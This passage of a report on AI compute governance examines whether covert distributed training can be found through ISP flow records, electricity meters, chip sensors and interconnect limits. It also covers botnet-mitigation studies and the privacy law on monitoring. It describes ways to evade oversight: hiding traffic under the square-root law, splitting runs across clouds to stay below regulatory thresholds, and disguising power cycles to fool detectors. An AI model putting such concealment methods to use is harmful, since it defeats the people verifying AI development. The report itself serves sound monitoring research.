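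The square root comes from how random noise adds up. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is typically within about 50 of 5,000. In 40,000 tosses, it is typically within about 100 of 20,000. Four times as many tosses only double the usual variation. Extra heads can't be noticed if they are well within this variation, so the number that can be hidden also doubles. In the same way, four times as many uses of the channel allow only twice as many hidden bits.

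Under the square-root law, no detector can reliably find a message whose length stays below a level proportional to √n, where n is the number of times the channel is used. The share of the channel's capacity that a sender can hide shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and approaches zero as n grows.

Low-communication training needs to exchange data at a steady rate, so its total traffic grows in proportion to time, while the amount that can be hidden grows only with the square root of time. A generous assumption is that a network's ordinary traffic could hide all of a project's exchanges for one day. Over 40 days, about the length of the Agora run, it could then hide √40, or about 6.3, days' worth, and the project would exceed that limit more than sixfold. A job that only has to send data once, at the end, would be much less affected.

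The proof makes several assumptions:

- The noise is independent from one use to the next and follows a bell curve.
- The watcher knows exactly how strong the noise normally is and observes every use of the channel.
- The sender and receiver have shared a secret in advance, which the watcher doesn't know.

Real networks don't fit this description well. Ordinary traffic follows daily routines and comes in bursts, so it isn't independent noise. Nobody has an exact model of it, which is evident from the false alarms anomaly detectors raise. If the watcher is unsure what normal traffic looks like, more than √n bits may pass unnoticed, and in some versions of the problem the amount can grow in direct proportion to n. Detection is harder still if the watcher only samples the traffic.

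Other differences favour the watcher. Noise can hide a faint radio signal, but it can't hide the address on a packet. If two machines have never been in contact, there is no ordinary traffic between them to hide in, and a single flow record can reveal the link. The law describes how the limit grows, not how many bytes a particular network could conceal. It gives good reason to expect that large exchanges become harder to hide the longer they continue, but an investigator can't use it to work out how long to watch.

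## What internet providers can see and when they act

The fourth premise is that somebody can see the traffic pattern and is allowed to look for it. Internet providers are the natural candidates because many already keep flow records and can match an address to a customer. An outside researcher who finds a suspicious address usually learns only which company it belongs to.

*Opening Pandora's Box* (Booij, 2019) gives an idea of how much a very large provider can see. It used about four terabytes of flow records from a Tier 1 ISP, one of the companies whose networks form the internet's backbone. Public lists of malicious servers accounted for 1,105 servers during 2018, while machine learning and statistical tests labelled more than 188,000 as malicious. Many of those could be false alarms, given how poorly Disclosure's test results carried over to a real network. But even if nine in ten were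 wrong, the rest would still be about 17 times the number of listed servers.

Booij also studied a campaign in which attackers took control of up to 1.4 million MikroTik routers, about 70% of the company's devices worldwide, and made them insert mining code into the web pages that passed through. The computers of people who opened those pages then secretly mined Monero.

### What pooling would add

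Most providers see much less traffic than a Tier 1 company does. INTELLECT-1's nodes were on three continents, so a consumer ISP might have served one of them or none.

Suppose a project has 20 nodes that report to one server, and ten ISPs each serve two of them. Each ISP runs a detector that flags 65% of nodes and 1% of ordinary customers, then looks for servers that two flagged customers contact. Each ISP has a 42% chance of flagging both of its nodes (0.65²). If two ordinary customers of an ISP contact an unrelated server, the chance that both are flagged is one in 10,000 (0.01²), so five million such servers would produce 500 false alarms.

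If the ISPs combined their results, they would see about 13 flagged lines in contact with the project's server. They could then raise the threshold to five flagged lines and still almost certainly find the server. Among five million innocent servers with 20 customers each, about seven would reach that threshold by chance if the false alarms are independent.

Instead of exchanging all their flow records, the ISPs could each share a list of the servers that their flagged customers contact, which would leave out the traffic of the other 99% of customers. The ISP that connects the project's server to the internet can see more, because traffic from all 20 nodes arrives there. However, it can't name the customers behind the addresses, and it has no reason to look unless somebody tells it to.

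### Infections concentrate in a few networks

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) tested whether cooperation among thousands of ISPs is hopeless. It used data from a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody uses, so they receive only spam. About 138 million internet addresses contacted the trap between 2005 and 2008. Botnets sent most spam at the time, so these addresses are a reasonable stand-in for infected machines.

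Ten ISPs accounted for around 30% of the addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. Most of these ISPs were well-known companies that a government could easily reach, so an agreement among a few dozen of them would have covered a large share of the addresses.

Hidden AI training might be distributed quite differently from infected machines, which are mostly on consumer networks. Each INTELLECT-1 node had eight data-centre chips, which few people keep at home, so hosting companies and business networks could matter more than the 50 ISPs with the most spam. Consumer ISPs would be more relevant to a project like Agora, which ran mostly on consumer graphics processors.

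ISPs of similar size also differed by a factor of 100 or more in how many infected machines they tolerated. Even within the United States or Germany, the number varied at least tenfold, so national law and market conditions can't explain all of the difference. Thirty-four ISPs were among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years.

An internet provider that can identify a customer with an infected machine does not necessarily act. In an earlier study, one ISP with more than four million customers told researchers that it contacted about 1,000 infected customers a month. If only 1% of its customers had infected machines, that would be more than 40,000 people.

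### An experiment with quarantine

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European ISP that has several million customers to test what happens when a provider acts against Mirai, malicious software that infects devices such as cameras and home routers. More than 87% of the infected addresses they could classify worldwide belonged to consumer broadband networks.

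The ISP randomly assigned newly reported customers to one of three groups. It put the first group in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that allowed access to only 41 approved websites and showed a page explaining the infection. It emailed the second group and did not notify the third, a control group, for two weeks.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
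| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Quarantine worked, but email made no measurable difference. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which helps explain the high cleanup rate in the control group. However, restarting doesn't fix the vulnerability that Mirai exploits, and devices in the laboratory were reinfected within minutes. Yet only 5% of 97 customers whom the ISP had quarantined before the experiment showed signs of infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain the low rate of reinfection.

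The groups were small and came from one company, and the result might not hold for malicious software that survives a restart. But quarantine also appeared to work in a larger study without a control group. Çetin, Altena and colleagues examined 1,736 quarantines at a medium-sized ISP, where customers could easily release themselves the first two times they were quarantined. About two thirds did so, and 71% of those had removed the infection during their first quarantine.

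The ISP in the experiment learned of infections from daily reports by the Shadowserver Foundation, rather than by analysing its own traffic. Shadowserver is a non-profit organisation that collects evidence of infected machines from sources such as decoy devices. Çetin and colleagues also monitored about 300,000 unused internet addresses, where Mirai's scans for new victims arrived. They saw around 150 of the ISP's addresses a day, roughly ten times as many as Shadowserver reported, so the ISP was acting on a small fraction of the infections. The reports also depended on infected devices attacking other machines, so they would not include nodes that only train a model.

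Quarantine is also expensive. About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with 7.5% of those who got an email. In interviews with 76 customers, 17 said they were satisfied with the ISP's handling and nine were dissatisfied or angry, including some who ran small businesses over their home connection. An ISP pays for the support calls and may lose the customer, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked.

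### National schemes

Several countries have tried to share this work. In Germany, the internet industry association eco launched Botfrei in 2010 with some government money. Botfrei identified infected computers and asked ISPs to inform their owners. The owners could then get free removal tools from a website or help from a call centre, so the ISPs didn't have to provide all the support themselves.

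Dutch providers set up AbuseHub, a clearing house that collects reports of infected machines from outside sources and sends each report to the provider responsible for the machine's address. It replaced programmes that the two largest ISPs, KPN and Ziggo, had run separately, and by 2015 it covered most of the Dutch broadband market. AbuseHub doesn't pool the providers' flow records, so it couldn't be used for the 20-node calculation above.

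Under Japan's NOTICE program, which began in 2019, a government research institute tries common passwords on internet-connected devices across the country and gives ISPs the addresses of those it can log in to. The ISPs then warn their customers. Parliament had to change the law first, because logging in to other people's devices would otherwise have been illegal. The law originally allowed this work for five years, and Parliament later extended it. NOTICE finds vulnerable devices before anyone infects them, but a weak password doesn't show whether a device is taking part in a shared computation.

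*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested whether national anti-botnet centres speed up cleanup. The study used data on Conficker, a botnet that appeared in 2008. Defenders had taken over the domain names where its bots looked for instructions, and for almost six years they logged every machine that tried to connect. The criminals had abandoned the botnet, so the decline in infected machines mostly reflected cleanup and the replacement of old computers.

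For each of 62 countries, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of bots after the peak:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t₀))

Here H is the number of bots at the peak, t₀ is the week of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009 a week, so the number of bots fell by 37% a year.

Countries with anti-botnet centres did no better than the others. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear about half the time (p = 0.54). The use of unlicensed software and the general development of information technology together explained 78% of the variation in how large the botnet became relative to the number of vulnerable computers.

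This is weaker evidence against the centres than it sounds. Only a handful of the 62 countries had one, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Some centres started late, and eco's staff said much of Germany's work on Conficker predated Botfrei. ISPs may also have ignored the reports because the botnet was no longer dangerous. Asghari and colleagues reply that the centres were supposed to get ISPs to act. They add that Conficker machines were still worth cleaning, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker data.

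Earlier work was more favourable to government action. Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010) summarises a version of the spam research that found government efforts seemed to reduce infections at ISPs. That research compared broader policies, not national centres, and van Eeten and colleagues called the evidence limited. Finland is a more encouraging case. Its national security team, telecoms regulator and main ISPs have worked together since 2005, and it has had low infection rates for years. This shows that such cooperation can last, though one country's record can't show that it caused the low rates.

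### Aisuru and the incentive to act

ISPs have a stronger motive to act when infected customers damage the network. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site on computer crime, describes Aisuru, a botnet of about 300,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices. On 6 October 2025, its operators sent 29.6 terabits a second to a test server for a few seconds. In an attack two days later, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic were American ISPs, with AT&T first.

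Steven Ferguson, an engineer at an Australian ISP that Aisuru attacked, told KrebsOnSecurity that the outgoing traffic had begun to slow the connections of uninfected customers. He had seen 500 gigabits per second coming from Comcast's network alone. Comcast replied that it could handle the traffic and that its network wasn't affected.

Other providers had more trouble. Dobbins (2025) reports in *ASERT Threat Summary* that outgoing attacks of more than 1.5 terabits a second seriously disrupted several broadband companies, and that some attacks made parts of routers fail. He works for Netscout, which sells protection against such attacks, so he has an interest in stressing the danger. He also notes that Aisuru's devices can't fake their addresses, so an ISP can trace the traffic to individual customers. Even so, many operators had no system for stopping attacks that began on their own networks.

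Telecommunications companies were also the main victims of Aisuru's attacks, according to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025). Damage from outside attacks and congestion inside their own networks now give ISPs good commercial reasons to look at what their customers' devices send.

A hidden computation would give ISPs no such reason. If all of Aisuru's devices took part in the October test, each sent about 100 Mbit/s. An INTELLECT-1 node averages at least 30 Mbit/s in each direction, which is not far from that rate, but a botnet has far more machines. A thousand such nodes spread over a country would upload 30 Gbit/s, about a seventeenth of the traffic Ferguson saw leave Comcast. The ISPs would hardly notice it, and their customers would be paying for the bandwidth.

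Aisuru's operators have also moved towards renting out the devices as residential proxies. KrebsOnSecurity reports that a glut of proxies from Aisuru and other sources is helping AI projects collect data from websites. This traffic is harder to notice than a flood and does much less harm to the ISP.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) explains that one of them, Kimwolf, could reach devices inside home networks that a router would normally protect. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), lists some 20 companies and organisations that helped, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cloudflare and Shadowserver. None of the five American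 ISPs that Ferguson named as the largest sources is on the list. They may have helped in ways that the department didn't mention, but the operation evidently depended heavily on companies that don't sell home internet connections.

### What the law allows

European Union law treats traffic data as confidential. Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, providers must erase or anonymise it once they no longer need it to deliver the communication, with exceptions such as billing. They can use it to keep their networks secure, and the EU's general data protection law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data when the processing is necessary and proportionate. An ISP therefore has a legal basis for looking for bots, but it would struggle to justify a search for unusual but harmless computation as network security.

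EU law limits governments' power to order ISPs to keep records of everyone. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required providers to store traffic data for between six months and two years. In 2016 it ruled that governments may not require general retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. In 2020 it allowed an exception for serious threats to national security. It also allowed general retention, for a limited period, of the addresses from which people connect, but that wouldn't cover flow records, which also show whom people contact.

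American law gives companies more freedom. A provider may record addressing information to run and protect its network. Federal law on stored communications generally lets it share records with other companies if they don't include the content of communications, although other rules, such as those for cable operators, can restrict this. The provider usually can't give these records to the government voluntarily. Investigators need a subpoena for a customer's name, and for more detailed records they need at least a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation. Investigators who wanted to search everybody's traffic would not have such facts at the start.

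The constitutional position is less settled. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they reveal those numbers to the telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to extend this reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, and required a warrant for them. The decision was narrow and left open whether months of flow records deserve the same protection.

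The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from lawsuits when they exchange information about threats, if they first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the next month with a temporary extension. The act defines a threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a computer system or its data. A botnet clearly qualifies, but a training run on machines whose owners have agreed to it does not, even if the developer is avoiding a regulation. A systematic search for such runs would probably need new laws in both the United States and Europe.

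### The case against general monitoring

Opponents of general monitoring hold that the state should have a reason to suspect people before it watches them, and that recording everyone to find a few offenders reverses this. The Court of Justice objected in 2014 that the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime. It added that such retention was likely to give people "the feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance". People who feel watched may hesitate to look up an illness or contact a journalist, even if no official ever opens the records.

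They also argue that good intentions don't make a monitoring system safe, because a later government can search its records for political opponents and a thief can steal them. The Internet Engineering Task Force took a similar position in 2014, when it declared pervasive monitoring an attack that protocol designers should work to prevent. It gave a technical reason, that a protocol can't block hostile observers while allowing well-meaning ones, because both do the same thing. The declaration explicitly covers metadata.

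Supporters of traffic analysis can reply that inspecting flow records is much less intrusive than reading messages. The records contain no words or pictures, providers often have them already, and software can examine them so that people see only the lines it flags.

Metadata is revealing on its own. Suppose a household's records show connections to a cancer clinic, then to a pharmacy and a few days later to a support group. Anyone who can match the addresses to those organisations can guess what has happened without reading a message. Metadata is also easier than text to search on a large scale, because every record has the same fields. An observer can take just seconds to list everyone who contacted a certain address.

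How intrusive a search is depends partly on what it looks for. If a router records one packet in 10,000, a 46-packet visit to a web page has less than a 0.5% chance of appearing in the records, while a 10-gigabyte model update leaves hundreds of recorded packets. An ISP that searched these records only for repeated transfers of many gigabytes would see little of what most people consider private. This would partly answer the privacy objection, at least for the training methods in use today. A search for small, regular messages would require much more detailed records of everyone's traffic.

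False alarms are a separate privacy problem. A nationwide search might flag a million or so innocent lines, and each would require a closer look at the customer's traffic or a visit to the customer's home. A court could require ISPs to withhold customers' names until an investigator has stronger evidence, which would limit the harm but also slow the investigation.

### Customers who don't want help

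The botnet schemes rely on customers not wanting an infection, and those customers don't need to understand the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers in the Mirai study ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera, but most got rid of the infection anyway.

A willing participant in a hidden project has no reason to cooperate with the ISP. A notice from the ISP would only warn the project's organizers that someone had detected it. If the ISP restricted the connection, the customer could say that the traffic was a backup or a scientific simulation, and the ISP would have no easy way to check. It might also cut off a customer who had broken neither the law nor their contract. The existing schemes could still deal with hijacked nodes if somebody reported them.

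Cooperation between ISPs would also be harder to maintain than it is against botnets. When one provider removes bots, the others receive less spam and fewer attacks, so each has some reason to cooperate. They would gain nothing comparable if another provider found part of a training run on its network. A government would have to ask providers to look, and would presumably also have to pay them.

### Training split across cloud companies

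A developer could also rent the computers from several cloud companies and split the run among them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this compute structuring, a term similar to structuring in banking, which means splitting a deposit into sums too small for the bank to report.

Suppose a regulation applies to training runs above 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer rents machines from four companies and performs 4 × 10^24 operations at each, for a total of 1.6 × 10^25. Each company sees a job well below the threshold. It can see that the job regularly exchanges gigabytes with addresses at its competitors, but not who has rented the machines there or what those machines are doing.

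The competitor has the missing information. Both companies' records of an exchange would contain the same pair of addresses, similar times and nearly the same number of bytes, so matching them would be simple unless the data passed through a relay or storage service. The companies could then compare how much computing the customers at both ends had bought. But each would have to tell a competitor about its customers' business, which contracts and privacy law may forbid. They would also find many innocent matches, because companies often copy data from one cloud to another as a precaution.

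Cloud companies still have an easier task than ISPs. They know which customers have rented large numbers of AI chips, so they could ignore everyone else and begin with a much higher base rate. They also have bills and contracts to check, which matters if the developer has used a different name at each company. In 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggested combining customer identity checks with workload monitoring, but warned that work on both was too slow to keep up with the risk. Even a complete system would cover only rented machines, so investigators would depend on ISPs to detect a project that owned its hardware.

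## Traffic compared with electricity use as evidence

An investigator who can't get flow records might ask the electricity supplier for meter readings instead. Computing uses electricity whether or not the machines communicate, and almost every building already has a meter.

Electricity use indicates how much work one site is doing, while traffic shows that sites are in contact and how much data they exchange. A server that mines cryptocurrency and a server that trains a shared model can draw the same power, and only their traffic would distinguish them. If 500 thermometers report to one server, their traffic looks coordinated, but an electricity meter would show that they compute almost nothing.

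No study seems to have tested both traffic and electricity use as signals of the same dispersed computation, so anyone judging the claim that traffic is more reliable has to compare results from separate studies.

### How much computing a meter reveals

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power use of a server with eight H100 chips, the same number and type as in an INTELLECT-1 node. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts (kW) when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model. The chips use at most about 5.6 kW of that, at 700 watts each, and the other processors, memory and fans use the rest.

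A meter can therefore show that such a server is busy, but not how much it has computed. The same server trained an image classifier twice, with the same number of passes through the data. It used 123 kilowatt-hours (kWh) when it processed the images in small batches and 30 kWh with large ones. Anyone estimating the amount of training from electricity alone would have thought the small-batch run was four times as large.

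Energy estimates are more accurate when more is known about the work. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, predicted the energy use of training runs with an average error of 11.4% when they knew how many operations the servers performed. Estimates from the manufacturer's power rating were off by 27% to 37%. However, nobody in those runs was trying to mislead an observer measuring electricity use.

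Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared work an operator could add to declared work if an inspector saw only the total energy. Their energy limit is

hidden work ≤ ((r₁ − r₀) × declared work + E) / r₂

Here r₁ is the most energy a declared operation could plausibly take, r₀ is the least it could plausibly take, and r₂ is the least a hidden operation could take. E is the uncertainty about everything else, such as fans and idle power.

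If an operator declares 100 units of work that could each take between 0.8 and 1.2 joules, the inspector has to accept any total up to 120 joules. If the declared work actually takes 80 joules, the remaining 40 could power 80 hidden units at 0.5 joules each, even if the fans' energy use is known exactly.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100 chips that the hidden work could reach 116% of the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which runs faster. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when the inspector had much more information and could, for example, run the declared work again under the same conditions.

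Investigators searching for hidden nodes usually have no declared work to compare energy use with. Total energy use still puts an upper limit on how much computation a home could be doing. For example, a home that uses 1.2 kW on average can't contain a busy eight-H100 server.

### A cycle of about one second

The timing of power use is more informative than the total. In ordinary training, the chips compute at high power, draw less while they exchange gradients, and then start the next step. In a large data centre this cycle takes roughly one second. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

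The drops add up because the chips wait for one another. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 200 watts. If they vary in step, the site's total power swings by 2 megawatts. If they vary independently, the typical swing is 20 kilowatts, which is √10,000, or 100, times the swing of one chip. Chips that answer users' questions behave more like the second case because requests arrive at different times.

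These swings also occur in real systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Meta's report that power fluctuated by tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Newkirk and colleagues also found characteristic power fluctuations in servers training transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and warned that these fluctuations might affect the electricity grid's stability.

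*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the three researchers who studied the energy limit, tests whether an inspector could detect the cycle with a meter on a data centre's power supply. Searching for one fixed frequency works badly because the cycle's length changes when an overheated chip or a congested link slows every step, sometimes for hours.

Their detector cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes slowly from piece to piece, using the score

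V = (1/N) × max [ Σ Lⱼ − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of pieces and kⱼ is the frequency band chosen in piece j. Lⱼ is the logarithm of that band's strength relative to the typical band in the same piece. λ is the penalty for moving to a neighbouring band, and the researchers set it to 1.

If the training cycle is 20 times as strong as the typical band, each piece adds ln 20, or about 3, to the sum. When the cycle moves by one band, following it subtracts 1 but still adds 3. In power use without a steady cycle, the strongest band varies widely from piece to piece, so any path must include large penalties or weaker bands. One simulated recording without a large training run scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

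The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A fixed-frequency test found 98% when the cycle was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. The researchers therefore combined the evidence over time, with a limit of 0.1% on false alarms per site. When runs used the strongest disguise the researchers found, this test caught 44% of them within an hour and 87% within a day. Some of the remaining runs would probably have escaped however long the meter ran.

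In an experiment with a small language model (30 million parameters), training with that disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same quality. The increase could be quite different for a large model.

All the power recordings in these tests were simulated. The researchers based the training cycle on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of how power varies when a data centre answers users' questions. Real user traffic might look more regular than they assumed, which would raise the false-positive rate.

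Because the detector tests for a regular cycle, it could also raise a false alarm over a large batch of automated questions to a language model or a scientific program that repeats similar steps. Even the power controls on a single A100 produced a cycle of two to three seconds whenever its load varied. The researchers suggest keeping a list of such harmless cycles for each site, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves.

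### Sensors closer to the chips

A sensor on an individual chip can distinguish more kinds of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't been trained on. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it hadn't been trained on them. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%.

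*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips take of themselves once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Its classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine types of graphics processor, including consumer cards, but 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised work. Classifiers trained on readings from a consumer card were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A machine's owner could also falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

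An inspector could record the permitted work and look for anything different, instead of learning what training looks like. Kimpson tested this on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). The method caught all 188 periods of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a site with 1,000 chips would have about 2,700 false alarms a day. The method can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains while the inspector is recording the permitted work.

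These sensors need access to the machines, so they can check a known site but can't search a country for unknown ones. Their readings also don't reliably indicate what a building's electricity meter would detect.

### Scattered nodes and slow meters

Low-communication training reduces traffic between sites but doesn't remove the cycle inside each site. The chips in an INTELLECT-1 node still had to exchange data at every step. Electricity use could therefore, in principle, reveal a node whose internet traffic was too small to notice.

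The cycle is much harder to see in a small node. Working in step makes the cycle easier to see across 10,000 chips but makes almost no difference with eight, and a single chip has no others to wait for. On one A100, the cycle was only about 0.4% of the card's power, or a few watts.

This detector would also have missed INTELLECT-1, because the run's steps took about 23 seconds and the detector searched only for cycles of up to about three seconds. An inspector could extend the search to slower cycles but would need longer recordings.

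Household meters add another difficulty. They usually report a total every 15 to 60 minutes, which averages out anything faster. If a cycle repeats f times a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the meter shrinks the swing by a factor of

|sin(πfτ)| / (πfτ)

When power use swings on a one-second cycle, averaging it over half a second leaves about 64% of the swing. Averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 0.035%, so a 1.6 kW swing would shrink to about half a watt.

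Infrequent synchronisation can create a second cycle that is slow enough for such a meter to detect. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for 38 minutes and then paused for nearly eight while they exchanged updates worldwide. If a node drew 7.9 kW while computing and dropped to its idle power of 1.9 kW during the pause, a 15-minute reading that contained the whole pause would average about 4.8 kW, compared with 7.9 kW for the readings before and after it. The real drop would be smaller, because the node's ordinary processors were busy combining the updates.

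This slow cycle depends on the training method. The pause between American nodes lasted only 103 seconds, which would lower a 15-minute reading by about 0.7 kW. With Streaming DiLoCo, nodes continue training during the exchange, so the reading might not visibly drop.

The nodes of INTELLECT-1 were in up to eight data centres, not in homes, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. If such a data centre used 10 megawatts, one node would account for less than a thousandth of its load. The facility detector's tests covered only training runs that used at least a fifth of the site's AI power.

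### One node in watts and bytes

Even without a visible cycle, a node could stand out because it uses so much electricity or data. Allowing for the pauses, an INTELLECT-1 node would average about 7 kW, or 5,000 kWh in a 30-day month. Sending and receiving at its minimum rate of 30 Mbit/s, it would transfer about 10 terabytes a month each way. If the nodes combined their updates around a ring, the total would be closer to 18 terabytes each way.

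The table includes a hypothetical American home that averages 1.2 kW and transfers 700 gigabytes a month, less than a tenth of it uploads. These round figures are close to recent averages. The table also includes an invented office with 50 staff and a home computer with one powerful consumer graphics card. The whole computer draws 600 watts. While training a model of one billion parameters, it exchanges one gigabyte in each direction every 45 minutes.

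| | Average power | Data sent per month | Data received per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1.2 kW | Under 70 GB | About 650 GB |
| Office with 50 staff | 15 kW | 1 TB | 4 TB |
| INTELLECT-1 node | 7 kW | 10 to 18 TB | 10 to 18 TB |
| One consumer card, training | 0.6 kW | 1 TB | 1 TB |
| One consumer card, searching for a key | 0.6 kW | 3 kB | 3 kB |

In a home, the INTELLECT-1 node would stand out in both electricity and traffic records, because it would raise electricity use almost sevenfold and uploads more than 140-fold. A charging electric car draws about as much power as the node, but usually for only a few hours at a time.

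The consumer card would raise the home's electricity use by half. Electric heating in a cold month or a new hot tub could easily do the same. The card's uploads would be at least 14 times the usual amount, which is harder to explain, although a household with several security cameras that record to the cloud might match it.

In the office, the consumer card would increase electricity use by only 4% but double the uploads. The INTELLECT-1 node would increase electricity use by nearly half and multiply the uploads by at least 11. The node would be easier to spot in night-time readings, when the office might otherwise draw 5 kW, but an office may also run backups at night.

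The node's traffic stands out more against a household's average upload rate than against the speed of its line. Most households leave their line idle for most of the day, and uploads of 70 gigabytes a month average about 0.2 Mbit/s. The node's 30 Mbit/s is far above that average, although it is only half the 60 Mbit/s that Epoch AI takes as a typical consumer upload speed.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case. A card searching for an encryption key uses as much electricity as one training a model, but it produces too little traffic to notice. Cryptocurrency mining produces similarly little traffic, though a detector can recognise its repeated messages. For these jobs, measuring electricity use would be more useful than measuring traffic volume.

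### Bandwidth limits at a known site

Traffic can be much stronger evidence when the site is known and its operator has accepted restrictions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on AI risk, have proposed limiting the data that groups of chips can exchange within a data centre. Operators could then use the chips to answer users' questions but not to train large models.

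Interconnect limits rely on a large difference in traffic between training a model and using it to answer questions. Copies of a model that answer questions don't need to communicate with each other, while copies in training have to combine their gradients. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by MIRI, estimates that conventional training of a 671-billion-parameter model requires each server to exchange around 100 gigabytes a second. A server that only answers questions needs about one megabyte a second.

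In a test on two servers with two A100 chips each, training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the servers. Answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. A threshold of one megabyte a second therefore separated training from the other work.

The test also included DiLoCo with 500 steps between synchronisations. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

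A hard limit would slow low-communication training much less than conventional training. At one megabyte a second, sending a full set of gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model would take about 15 days at each step, while sending INTELLECT-1's 10-gigabyte update would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes. Training could continue, but each round, including 38 minutes of computing, would take roughly four and a half times as long. However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which this transfer would trigger.

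The limits have other weaknesses. Loading a model onto the servers exceeds them, so they would need exceptions. Reinforcement learning may stay below them because much of the work is generating answers. In the test, the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could report false numbers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this and call for more secure versions.

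The same threshold would be useless to an ISP, because a single high-quality video stream can exceed one megabyte a second (8 Mbit/s). At a known site, an inspector can forbid traffic that would be normal elsewhere, and so doesn't have to find a few nodes among millions of innocent customers.

### Where each signal is stronger

The table compares the records that already exist for ordinary buildings with a fast power meter at a known data centre.

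| | Ordinary electricity meter | Fast meter at a data centre | ISP flow records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Energy used at one site | A regular cycle typical of training | Contact between sites and the volume exchanged |
| Smallest node likely to stand out | A few kilowatts in a home | Unknown; tests covered large groups of chips | A few gigabytes of uploads a day in a home |
| Innocent look-alikes | Heating, car charging, mining | Batch processing, simulations, power controls | Backups, cameras, file sharing |
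| Who holds the sensor | Electricity company | Inspector | ISP |
| Time between readings | 15 to 60 minutes | Half a second or less | Start and end of each recorded flow |
| Cost of concealment | Not measured | 93% more computation in a small test | Not measured |

Developers have a reason to reduce traffic because slow exchanges leave expensive chips idle. Low-communication training, which was not intended to hide computation, has cut traffic several hundredfold with some loss of quality. More efficient chips also reduce the electricity needed for a given computation, but every operation still takes some energy. Traffic is therefore likely to shrink faster than power use.

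In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring by ISPs as "very low", but also expects sufficiently small nodes to escape electrical detection. The rating is Rahman's judgement rather than a measured detection rate. The comparison with household uploads suggests that ISPs could at least flag nodes that train with the methods of 2024 to 2026 as heavy uploaders, if they record enough of the traffic. They would still have to distinguish these nodes from the many other customers who upload a lot.

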